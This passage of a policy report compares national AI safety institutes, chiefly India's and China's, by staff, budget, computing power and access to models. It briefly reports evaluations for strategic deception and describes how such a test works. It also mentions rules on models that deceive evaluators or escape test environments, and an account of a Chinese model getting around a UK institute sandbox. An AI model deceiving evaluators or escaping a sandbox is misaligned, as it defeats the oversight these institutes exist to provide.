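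No appointment appears to have followed by late November. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that the number of safety projects would grow once the institute was formally constituted (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). Six weeks later an Observer Research Foundation researcher wrote in Mint's *AI governance* (2026) that efforts to make the institute operational were still under way.

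The Mission, which hosts the institute, also had no chief executive after Abhishek Singh left the ministry, according to Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*. In June 2026 the government gave the job to Saurabh Vijay, who kept his post as head of the agency that runs India's national identity numbers. A part-time chief has less time for a small new unit, but the vacancy can't explain why the director's post went unadvertised throughout 2025.

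The institute's pillar of the Mission also has a very small budget. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) puts the Mission's five-year budget at 103.7 billion rupees, of which safety and trust receive 204.6 million, or 0.2 per cent. Overheads and contingencies receive five times as much. Spread evenly over five years, the safety money is less than US$500,000 a year, about a twentieth of what the US centre usually gets. If IndiaAI divided the full five-year amount among the 13 projects, each would receive less than US$200,000 and nothing would remain for the hub.

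The government drew up this budget before it announced the institute, and it may pay the hub's staff from another line. The government gave the Mission as a whole 20 billion rupees for the 2025–26 fiscal year, later cut that to 8 billion, and allocated 10 billion for the following year. India could give the hub several times its present allocation without new funds from parliament.

Computing power should be the easiest part. The Mission had put more than 45,000 AI chips into a shared pool by June 2026, and almost 80 per cent of them were idle, according to a recent report quoted by Financial Express. Researchers and public bodies could rent one for 65 rupees an hour. At that price, the 40 or so chips that South Korea's institute probably uses would cost about 23 million rupees for a year, roughly a ninth of the safety pillar's five-year budget. India can therefore cheaply test large models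 with downloadable weights, provided it can hire people who know how to run the tests.

Indian models would be an obvious place to start. EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one modern chip. But the Mission pays for the development of Indian models and has set aside almost a hundred times as much money for that as for safety. An institute inside the Mission would therefore have a conflict of interest like the one Canada's institute has with Cohere.

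### What the guidelines and the summit added

In November 2025, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) gave the institute a broader job. According to the law firm JSA, the guidelines put it in charge of research, risk assessment, safety testing and draft standards. A separate group, advised by a committee of experts, would coordinate policy across ministries. In February 2026, a year after the minister announced the institute, a government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed it among the bodies that the guidelines recommend creating.

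The ministry set up the other two bodies in April 2026. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the group includes the government's principal scientific adviser and chief economic adviser, and that the committee has members from two Indian Institutes of Technology and from industry associations. The committee is to assess new AI abilities and identify risks. A ministry can form a committee by appointing people who keep their other jobs, which is much quicker than building a team of testers. Until the institute has such a team, the committee will have to rely on developers' own results and foreign evaluations.

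India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in focus at the summit from safety towards the spread and use of AI, which suited India's interest in development. The summit's main safety initiative was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, red-teaming methods and auditing tools for countries that cannot afford to build their own. By the end of the month, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*.

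India hosts the secretariat of the Commons, and the institute would be a natural place to house it. The citizens' auditing toolkit and the agricultural benchmark could go into the collection, since their teams intend them for public use. Contributions are voluntary, so the Commons can offer only what someone has already built. It does not give India or its partners access to unreleased models.

Agencies that already had staff produced more guidance than the institute did. In May 2026, India's computer emergency response team published a plan for dealing with AI-assisted cyber-attacks, and in November it published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems across sectors. The health ministry launched a platform for benchmarking medical AI, and the central bank drafted rules on the risks of models used in finance.

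### Thirteen projects and no national tester

Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Global Innovation Square, an initiative linked to the Observer Research Foundation, sharply criticized the delay in the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that no Indian body, public or private, exists solely to test the models released to Indian users. He argued that India could not yet evaluate frontier models itself and would therefore have little evidence to offer when other countries and companies wrote the standards. He also argued that the armed forces should not have to rely on a supplier's own tests of an AI system that might inform decisions about using force.

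Chaudhuri wants the institute to have the standing of the Atomic Energy Commission or the national space agency, and a leader of similar stature. Both agencies grew into large organisations with their own laboratories, whereas the institute is a small office that hands out projects. He objects to its low status and slow start, but does not ask it to drop its partner institutions.

The projects support his case. According to their published descriptions, five of the 13 concern tools or benchmarks for testing AI systems, three detect deepfakes, and five aim to improve models or the data behind them. None measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Anvil comes closest to the security work of the British and American institutes, but it looks for weaknesses in an AI system rather than measuring what the system could do to others.

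Even the domestic programme had produced little that outsiders could use. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same October event as Shrivastava that India had not created "a single AI safety benchmark". He was criticising a programme that included his own institute in two of its 13 projects. He may have slightly overstated the problem, since the agricultural project is meant to deliver a benchmark and other work on Indian benchmarks has begun. But Chaudhuri, who mentions that other work, thought a benchmark was only as useful as the institution that can run it.

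If all the projects succeed, India would have an unlearning method in Jodhpur, a voice detector in Kharagpur and a bias benchmark for farming, each with its own data, software and staff. To turn them into a national evaluation, somebody would have to choose a model, run the relevant tools on it in the same way each time, compare the results with those of earlier models and take responsibility for the conclusion. The director, whose post has been advertised, would oversee that work.

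The institute does not appear to have evaluated any frontier model by late 2026. It may yet get a legal role, because on 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). On 18 November, the Mint article still described the paper as upcoming. If the eventual rules require independent tests, the government will need to decide whether the hub, its partners or an agency such as the computer emergency response team should run them.

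## An association of existing laboratories: China

China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on 11 February 2025, at the association's first event, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who also advises China's cabinet, called it the country's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dealings with other countries' institutes. Xue also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose account of the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), lists the member institutions but no director, staff or budget.

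The association's Chinese name translates as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". In the fullest study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that the English name stresses safety for foreign audiences, while the Chinese name puts development first for domestic ones. They also think the English name may use "association" rather than "network" to avoid confusion with the International Network.

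### Eight members and no staff

The eight founding members are universities, research institutes and bodies that work for the industry ministry.

| Kind of member | Institutions | Testing work |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Tsinghua builds safety benchmarks and automated tests |
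| State-backed AI laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Both evaluate models for risks |
| Industry ministry bodies | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | CAICT evaluates models |

Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

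The association's prominence comes from its people. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, has warned publicly that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her in mid-2025.

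The association's website named ten experts without giving their roles, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The site was only in English. The association's address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, which suggests that it is not a separate legal entity. If so, one of its members would have to sign any confidentiality agreement with a developer, as in France's network of state agencies.

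In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that the association had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), by the same three researchers, reported no change that October. Members presumably pay for the association's events and lend people to run them. The Tsinghua institute's July 2026 description of a "collaborative network" suggests that little had changed by then.

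The association's place in government is also unclear. Its founders say it has the government's support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues thought the commission might be the association's sponsor but could not confirm it. DigiChina found no clear sign that the association was a government office, though some of its members belong to ministries and the state supervises every member.

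### Why China chose an association

State-linked laboratories were already doing much of the work of an AI safety institute. In October 2024, four months before the launch, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* used public sources to identify government-linked institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. Most of the association's members were among them. As in France, a new unit would have had to compete with existing bodies for specialists.

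Several groups wanted to serve as China's AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. This is apparently the network whose contribution Araujo and colleagues could not identify. In July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some observers expected a national institute to follow. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites presented as representing a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed for months.

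By bringing the main institutions together, the government avoided choosing one over the others. But DigiChina noted that the founding list left out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and a similar group in Shanghai, although Zeng became one of the association's leading figures.

There may have been a similar contest between ministries, but the evidence is weaker. The cyberspace regulator and the science and industry ministries had all shaped China's AI rules, and the economic planning agency had recently gained influence. A separate testing agency would have needed a place under one of them. Singer and colleagues found that the association's position in the bureaucracy was unsettled. This is consistent with competing claims but does not prove that they determined the association's form.

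The association also gave foreign governments one body to deal with. Chinese representatives had attended every international AI safety summit, but China was not among the International Network's founding members in November 2024. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings at the launch in San Francisco. DigiChina considered several explanations for China's absence, including bureaucratic delay and exclusion by the organisers, but could not settle on one. As an official counterpart, the association at least removed the objection that China had no institute to represent it.

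Singer and colleagues add that an association could take part in international discussions without placing new requirements on Chinese developers. Their account draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media articles and party documents, but the motive is their inference.

### Shanghai's tests of frontier models

The best-documented testing by a member came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models, then used it to analyse a range of Chinese and foreign models.

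The analysis covered risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, including strategic deception, AI that does research and development on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for deception, an evaluator can give a model a goal that is easier to reach by deceiving its user, then check whether the model misleads the user.

The Shanghai laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software. Shared software makes it easier for testers to repeat each other's tests, though results still depend on the prompts, the tools given to the model and the number of attempts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that the Chinese study had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it covered and its methods. Elmgren and colleagues still considered China's testing much less developed than that of the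 United States and Britain.

The study appeared five months after the association's launch, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the association was hosting panels. But the laboratory already had the researchers, used British software and worked with an organisation that was not a founding member of the association. The association probably brought the results a larger foreign audience, though there is no sign that it commissioned or paid for the tests.

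### Benchmarks at Tsinghua and CAICT

At the same conference a year later, Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. He grouped the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", and argued that reproducible evaluations build trust.

The Tsinghua institute's account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), names no models and gives no scores, so it shows that the team was working on evaluation methods but not how well the methods worked. Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" at the same event. Maturity models usually grade how well an organisation manages a process, so this one is probably closer to an audit than to a test of what an AI system can do.

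The association's contribution to that meeting is easier to see than its contribution to the Shanghai study. It organised the meeting and brought Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory together to present methods to foreign specialists, though the researchers and the work still belonged to the members.

The Chinese word for safety also means security, and the 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to run assessments that mainly concerned politically sensitive content. Evaluations by CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory cover topics ranging from outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of some of these tests unclear. A high "safety" score could therefore mean that a model avoids forbidden political subjects, without measuring whether it would help someone make weapons.

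### What the association does itself

The association's own work is mostly diplomatic. At its launch it circulated a document with six proposals. It wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, and safety institutes to discuss common risks and exchange good practice. It also called for warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm, and urged leading AI countries to help developing ones build testing platforms. These were requests to governments and scientists, and did not commit the association to testing any models.

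More than 70 people attended its July 2026 meeting. Some belonged to conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which are all members of the International Network, and others came from the Netherlands and India. They discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes. Such meetings can help testers learn how others work, but this one was private, and the public account of it mentions no agreement.

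The association has also lent its name to companies' safety commitments. In December 2024, two months before the association launched, an industry alliance linked to CAICT published commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Their content closely followed the international commitments developers had made at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds and act when a model reached them.

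What happened next is disputed. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the association repeated and slightly expanded the Chinese commitments in July 2025, and that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader commented on their article that the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported how they were carrying out the original commitments. On either account, the alliance obtained the original commitments before the association existed.

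The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found specific published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count starts three years before the commitments, so it is not evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies.

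In July 2026 China created another channel for its AI diplomacy, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Because governments join it directly, it may take over some of China's work with developing countries. The association would then be most useful for contact with other safety institutes, its natural counterparts.

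### Does it count as a safety institute?

The association has some official recognition. The Paris summit's list of side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute, and Elmgren and colleagues place China among the jurisdictions that have one. Its reliance on existing institutions is no reason to exclude it from that group, since the French and Canadian institutes rely on them too. Its founding document also dealt directly with catastrophic risks, the British institute's original concern. France and India had announced their institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

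A safety institute normally tests models, but Singer and colleagues found that the association was not set up to do so independently. Shortly after the launch, the newsletter Geopolitechs wrote in *notes from the paris ai action summit* that the association was unlikely to play the role of the British and American institutes in the near future.

France's INESIA also has no testers of its own, but two government bodies steer it, and its members have published a programme of projects that outsiders can check. The Chinese association does not appear to have a comparable programme or anyone who could assign a test to a member. Japan's small secretariat struggled to draw on national laboratories, but it at least had people responsible for doing so.

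On this evidence, the association is China's diplomatic counterpart to the safety institutes but adds little technical capacity of its own. If it closed, the Shanghai laboratory and Tsinghua would keep their researchers, software and tests, but foreign institutes would lose a convenient point of contact.

### Regulators and the state benchmark

Chinese regulators have legal powers over developers that most safety institutes lack. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to complete security assessments and file information before launch, and officials can inspect training data and algorithms. Technology analyst Poe Zhao wrote in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that the rules do not give an independent evaluator continuing access while a company trains a model. The rules also do not give the association any part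 in the inspections.

China's rules and official guidance have begun to address the risks that the association's founders raised. The latest version of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. In May 2026 three agencies, including the cyberspace regulator, listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and officials have started drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China's approach includes outside testing, which could give laboratories such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory more work, whether or not the association is involved.

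As of late 2026, no state body appears to have taken over the testing of frontier models. The closest step came in July, when authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The National Industrial Information Security Centre launched the project and invited others to help, according to the Chinese technology site ITBear. The centre is not a founding member of the association.

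The benchmark is known to cover data leaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful content, alignment with approved values and robustness. These topics matter to a regulator of consumer services, but they do not include the cyber-attack and weapons risks that the Shanghai laboratory and the UK institute have tested for. If the government made the benchmark compulsory, the centre would gain an influence over developers that the association has never had.

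Foreign testers have published some of the most specific findings about Chinese models. The US centre assessed DeepSeek's models by name. In August 2026, according to researchers cited by The Standard, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (a closed test environment) that the UK institute was using. Because Chinese companies often release their model weights, the association's members could publish regular comparisons of Chinese models without access agreements.

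### The dialogue with Washington

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their teams had discussed AI earlier that month during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, as Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

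The association's members could contribute most to the testing part of the dialogue, but neither government has announced a role for the association. Americans attended its July meeting, which gives it some basis for a role, though American restrictions could get in the way. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing allows scientific discussion, but it gives American officials and researchers a reason to be cautious about joint technical work.

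An association without employees could not run the incident channel alone. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). As of 17 November, officials had not publicly said who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo also thought that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and in China only the government could impose that requirement.

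## The eight cases compared: what the housing sped up and what it slowed

By late 2026, only the United Kingdom and the United States had public evidence that government staff could test frontier models before release. The table compares all eight countries on the six indicators of technical capacity. The British count of tested models comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. Asterisks mark figures on which sources disagree.

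| Country | Opened | Staff | Money | Computing power | Access to unreleased models | Own tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nov 2023 | Over 200 (Sept 2025); over 100 technical (June 2026) | About £66m a year (2026) | Priority on machines worth over £1.5bn (June 2026) | By agreement; GPT-6 Astra before release (Sept 2026) | Over 30 models (2025–26 report)* |
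| United States | Feb 2024* | 30 (2024), 60 (March 2026) or 34 (Sept 2026)* | $10m from Congress, about $15m with a loan (fiscal 2026) | No public figure | By agreement with five developers (May 2026) | Over 40 evaluations (May 2026) |
| Japan | Feb 2024 | About 30 (March 2026) | 8.8bn yen, one supplementary budget (fiscal 2025) | No test facility of its own (April 2026) | None known (late 2026) | None known (late 2026) |
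| South Korea | Nov 2024 | 6 evaluators (Sept 2026); about 30 staff planned | 8.9bn won (2026) | 5 servers, 2 of them rented (Sept 2026) | Still a problem, says its director (Nov 2026) | Korean models only, as far as is public (Nov 2026) |
| Canada | Nov 2024 | No public figure (July 2026) | CA$50m over five years (2024); more promised (June 2026) | British machines for joint research (2024 agreement) | None known (2026) | None published (July 2026) |
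| France | Jan 2025* | None of its own; members lend people (2026) | No budget of its own known; €13.5m for an Inria programme (Sept 2026) | Planned (early 2026) | None known (Nov 2026) | None published (Nov 2026) |
| India | Announced Jan 2025, not formally set up (Oct 2026) | Director's post advertised (May 2026) | 205m rupees over five years (2026) | Could rent from a pool of 45,000 chips (June 2026) | None known (Nov 2026) | None known (Nov 2026) |
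| China | Feb 2025 | None (Oct 2025) | None of its own (Oct 2025) | Members' machines | None known (2026) | None; a member published tests (July 2025) |

Sources disagree most about the size of the US centre. J-AISI put it at about 60 people in March 2026. A week later Japan's Cabinet Office gave a figure of about 30, with a target of 80, but dated its information to 2024. Data that the South Korean lawmaker Lee Jung-heon obtained showed 34 in September 2026. J-AISI may have included people who work with the centre but aren't on its payroll, such as the guest researchers mentioned in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

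The other conflicts between the sources are smaller. J-AISI's slides of May 2026 date the US centre to February 2024, when it got a leader, although the government had announced it the previous November. They also put the French launch in February 2025, a few days after the official date. Wallsten counts at least 16 models that the UK institute tested before release, so DSIT's figure probably includes models that had already been released.

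### How fast the institutes grew

J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, 25 months after it opened, an average gain of 1.2 a month. J-AISI reports that the UK institute had about 200 that month, 28 months after it opened, or about seven a month. The Cabinet Office says the UK institute already had about 200 people in September 2025, 22 months after it opened, which makes the rate nine a month. That rate falls to about seven if the count starts in April 2023, when the government announced the taskforce that became the institute.

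The American centre's growth rate depends on which staff total is right. If it had 60 people in March 2026, it had gained 2.4 a month, twice J-AISI's rate. If it had 34 in September, it had gained 1.1 a month, slightly less than J-AISI.

Technical staff are a better measure. The UK institute gained just over three technical specialists a month up to June 2026, while South Korea's gained one evaluator every three or four months. The British figure includes researchers who do not run evaluations, so the gap in evaluator hiring is somewhat smaller.

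These are averages, and growth sometimes paused. Japan's governing party already described J-AISI as a team of 30 in December 2025, so it hardly grew over the next three months. To reach its target of 60 by March 2027, it would have to gain 2.5 people a month, twice its past rate. At the old rate, it would need almost 12 more years to reach the 200 people the prime minister wants. By then the UK institute would presumably be larger too, since the Cabinet Office gives its target as 300.

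### Host agencies and opening dates

Having a host agency did not reliably save time, though that is the usual argument for one. Japan's J-AISI opened inside IPA about two months after the prime minister asked for it. The British government was just as quick without a host agency, announcing its taskforce on 24 April 2023 and appointing a leader on 18 June, according to the Centre for Future Generations. South Korea took six months even though ETRI's administration was ready, and India's institute had not formally opened after 20 months inside the IndiaAI Mission.

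A directorate in a ministry and a centre hosted by a public agency can both hire staff and sign contracts through their parent body, so neither has to wait for a new legal entity. None of the eight governments appears to have created one for its institute. Having a host probably saves time compared with setting up an agency that needs its own law, but the eight cases include no such agency for comparison.

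A host can also supply the first staff, as ETRI did when it lent the South Korean institute eight people. That gives the institute a head start, but a small one if the host can't then help the team grow.

An early start is also a poor predictor of whether an institute tests models. The US and Japanese institutes both started work in February 2024 inside host organisations. US staff ran a joint pre-deployment test with British colleagues before the end of that year. J-AISI does not appear to have tested a frontier model on its own in almost three years.

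### Pay, headcount and information rules

Hosts may slow an institute later, when it tries to grow. J-AISI attributes part of its difficulty in hiring to limits on civil servants' pay and conditions, and the UK institute, which can pay specialists outside the normal scales, has grown much faster. Judging by the American figures, though, pay rules seem to matter less than the size of the budget.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated in 2026 what the US centre would need to carry out its tasks. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal scale, by 1.8 to cover overheads, which gives about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the centre's $10 million from Congress pays for 28 people, and the $15 million it had including its loan pays for 43, before any spending on computing power. The September count of 34 lies between the two. IFP's single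 rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, but the centre seems to be about as large as its money allows.

IFP points out that NIST can also pay senior researchers and team leaders above the federal pay ceiling under special hiring authorities. On a page updated on 30 September 2026, NIST (2026) said that the centre's Frontier Assessment and Partnerships teams were not hiring. If pay were the main obstacle, the centre would probably have vacancies it could not fill. The lack of hiring suggests a shortage of money, or a decision higher up, rather than a shortage of applicants.

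NIST may also have slowed the centre through its own priorities. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives NIST's latest budget as $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI and $10 million for the centre. IFP reports that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. They could therefore have doubled the centre's $10 million with a little over 1 per cent of that flexible money. But the money would have come from an older laboratory, and a small new unit is badly placed to win that argument. The White House or the Commerce Department may also have had a say, so NIST may not be solely responsible.

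There is little evidence that limits on headcount held back any hosted institute. The clearest example of such a limit, in South Korea, applies to ministries rather than to ETRI.

There is better evidence that information rules slow the work, because J-AISI describes from its own daily work how its partners' different policies and computer systems make it slow to respond. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office planned to use Japan's security clearance system so that J-AISI and its partners could manage sensitive information properly. But these rules mostly obstruct work between institutions, and J-AISI would face them in a ministry too if it still relied on four outside laboratories.

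### Experts on someone else's payroll

INESIA and the Chinese association gave their governments established specialists on the day they opened, but neither can tell those specialists what to do. J-AISI has its own secretariat but the same difficulty directing the specialists at its partners. It signed agreements with IPA and four research bodies, and in September 2025 it published what each partner was doing on AI safety.

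The government consulted the partners and the ministries in March 2026. Participants wanted a stronger J-AISI at the centre, but also wanted the institutions to keep their varied research. Some asked for a regular forum where partners could speak frankly, and one worried about having nowhere to discuss Japan's position abroad. The Cabinet Office then proposed to set up such exchanges, map the partners' work, look for gaps that J-AISI could fill and revise the agreements if necessary. The office was fitting J-AISI's work around its partners' work because J-AISI could not give them orders.

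Borrowed experts can still work quickly on subjects that their employers already care about. ANSSI led France's work on the security of AI products because it knew the field, and the other members joined in. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested frontier models for dangerous abilities without any apparent request from the Chinese association. Problems are more likely when a task is urgent or no employer wants it done. Neither INESIA nor the association has publicly faced such a task, so this claim rests on their formal arrangements and on Japan's experience.

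### What grants buy

Grants weaken a government's technical capacity when they take the place of a testing team. Canada's CIFAR has announced 24 safety projects and IndiaAI 13, but neither country has published its own evaluation of a named frontier model. The UK institute also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, which had chosen 60 projects by February 2026, but it kept its own testers.

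Canada could have afforded a small testing institute. At IFP's figure for the cost per person in the United States, and at about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, CA$10 million a year would employ about 20 specialists, with nothing left for machines or research grants. That is more than three times the number of evaluators in South Korea. The government instead gave CIFAR more than half of the money. This choice limited Canada's ability to test models, though the alternative would still have produced an institute only a fifth the size of Britain's technical team.

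India's safety allocation was too small to allow such a choice. A year's funding would pay for one person at American salaries. Indian salaries are far lower, but a serious testing team would still have needed more money.

### Standards and access to models

Writing technical standards takes people who know how committees work, and established agencies have them. In the year to March 2026, members of J-AISI's standards team served as secretaries in Japan's work on international AI standards and chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese ones. Each committee met six times. This work suits a body inside IPA and requires neither a supercomputer nor a developer's permission. ETRI also has a technical standards division. Neither J-AISI nor the South Korean institute appears to have gained regular access to unreleased models as a result.

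The US centre looks like an exception. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier. A standards agency clearly does not put developers off. But these companies had a reason to sign besides NIST's reputation, because the centre belongs to a government that can restrict exports of their models, as Anthropic discovered in 2026. We therefore can't tell from the agreements how much NIST's reputation contributed.

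Britain had neither advantage, since its institute belongs to a ministry with no long record in measurement and has no power over American exports. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The think tank calls this anecdotal, and a company has reasons to flatter a government that might regulate it. Still, it fits the order of events in Britain, where the government hired well-known researchers before it got access to models. Japan and South Korea signed memoranda with developers before they had many testers, and got less from those agreements.

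### Britain and America

The UK and US institutes opened within months of each other, recruited from some of the same companies and have both tested unreleased models. The UK institute is a directorate in a ministry, and the US institute is a centre inside an agency. They differ at least as much in money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of housing by comparing them.

IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, 85 times what Congress provides, to match the share of total government spending that Britain gives its institute. IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would need $84 million. Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center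 for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double the centre's 2026 funding but only enough for IFP's limited version.

Being close to the leading companies cannot explain Britain's lead, since most of those companies are American. An Associated Press story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación described Britain, home of the better-funded institute, as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies". Being near developers may help with hiring and access, and Google DeepMind's presence in London surely helped Britain. But France and China also have frontier developers, and their institutes employ no testers.

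Political backing separates the two institutes more clearly. Both lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025 and took on a narrower mission, which Wallsten describes as a similar fate. The UK AI Security Institute calls its new remit clearer and more focused. That description is self-interested, but later events support it. The institute went from about 90 technical specialists in September 2025 to more than 100 the next year, and its funding rose.

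The American centre lost two directors within months, stopped publishing test results and stopped hiring for at least two teams. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined in the centre. The American and British renamings looked alike, but British ministers kept supporting their institute afterwards.

The centre's record shows that a team inside a standards agency can do a good deal of testing on little money. Despite NIST's rules, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, with perhaps a third of the UK institute's staff. The two teams' totals do not show which did more work, because DSIT counts models rather than evaluations, and one simulated attack on a network can take far more work than a set of benchmark questions.

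The effects of housing and political backing are also hard to separate because backing can shape the housing. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted an institute quickly, and his government gave it special pay rules and a place close to ministers. A less interested government might have created a directorate with ordinary pay and a small budget. Some of the apparent advantage of the British form may therefore come from the government's backing.

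### Japan before and after the 2025 money

Japan's J-AISI can be compared with itself under the same host, since it stayed inside IPA while its supplementary budget grew about 23-fold in a year. Political backing grew at the same time, because the prime minister wanted an institute on the British scale.

The effect on staff was slow to appear. The Cabinet Office counted 31 people in April 2026, and J-AISI's slides of 21 May still gave the March figure of 30, with a plan to reach 60. Hiring takes time, and one round of supplementary funding cannot pay for permanent jobs, so a few months is too short a time to judge the effect.

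J-AISI's staffing in March 2027 will be better evidence of what has limited it. The number of researchers and engineers it recruits itself will matter more than total headcount, since officials on loan from ministries don't need competitive salaries. If it can hire specialists under the existing pay rules, money and political backing were probably the main limits. If the posts stay empty while the budget goes to contractors, IPA's rules and civil service pay will look much more important.

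Housing affected how the government could spend the new money, because the funds for at least one project pass through IPA to private companies. The UK institute, by contrast, had dozens of engineers who could start on a new project themselves.

### Japan and South Korea

The Japanese and South Korean institutes are similar in most respects except the kind of host. Both are inside public bodies, planned for or reached about 30 staff, and had small budgets until Japan's grew. Neither country had a domestic developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But Japan's host, IPA, mainly promotes technology and advises companies, while South Korea's host, ETRI, is a research laboratory.

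South Korea's institute, hosted by the research organisation ETRI, did not have a larger testing team than J-AISI, hosted by an agency that promotes IT, but the hosts may have influenced what the teams did. South Korea's institute evaluated models from the government's programme and a system for Kakao, while J-AISI concentrated on guides for companies. ETRI could lend people who already did technical research, which probably made testing a more natural first task. But the South Korean government was also paying for new models that needed testing, and J-AISI served twelve ministries and agencies, most of which could use a guide sooner than a benchmark.

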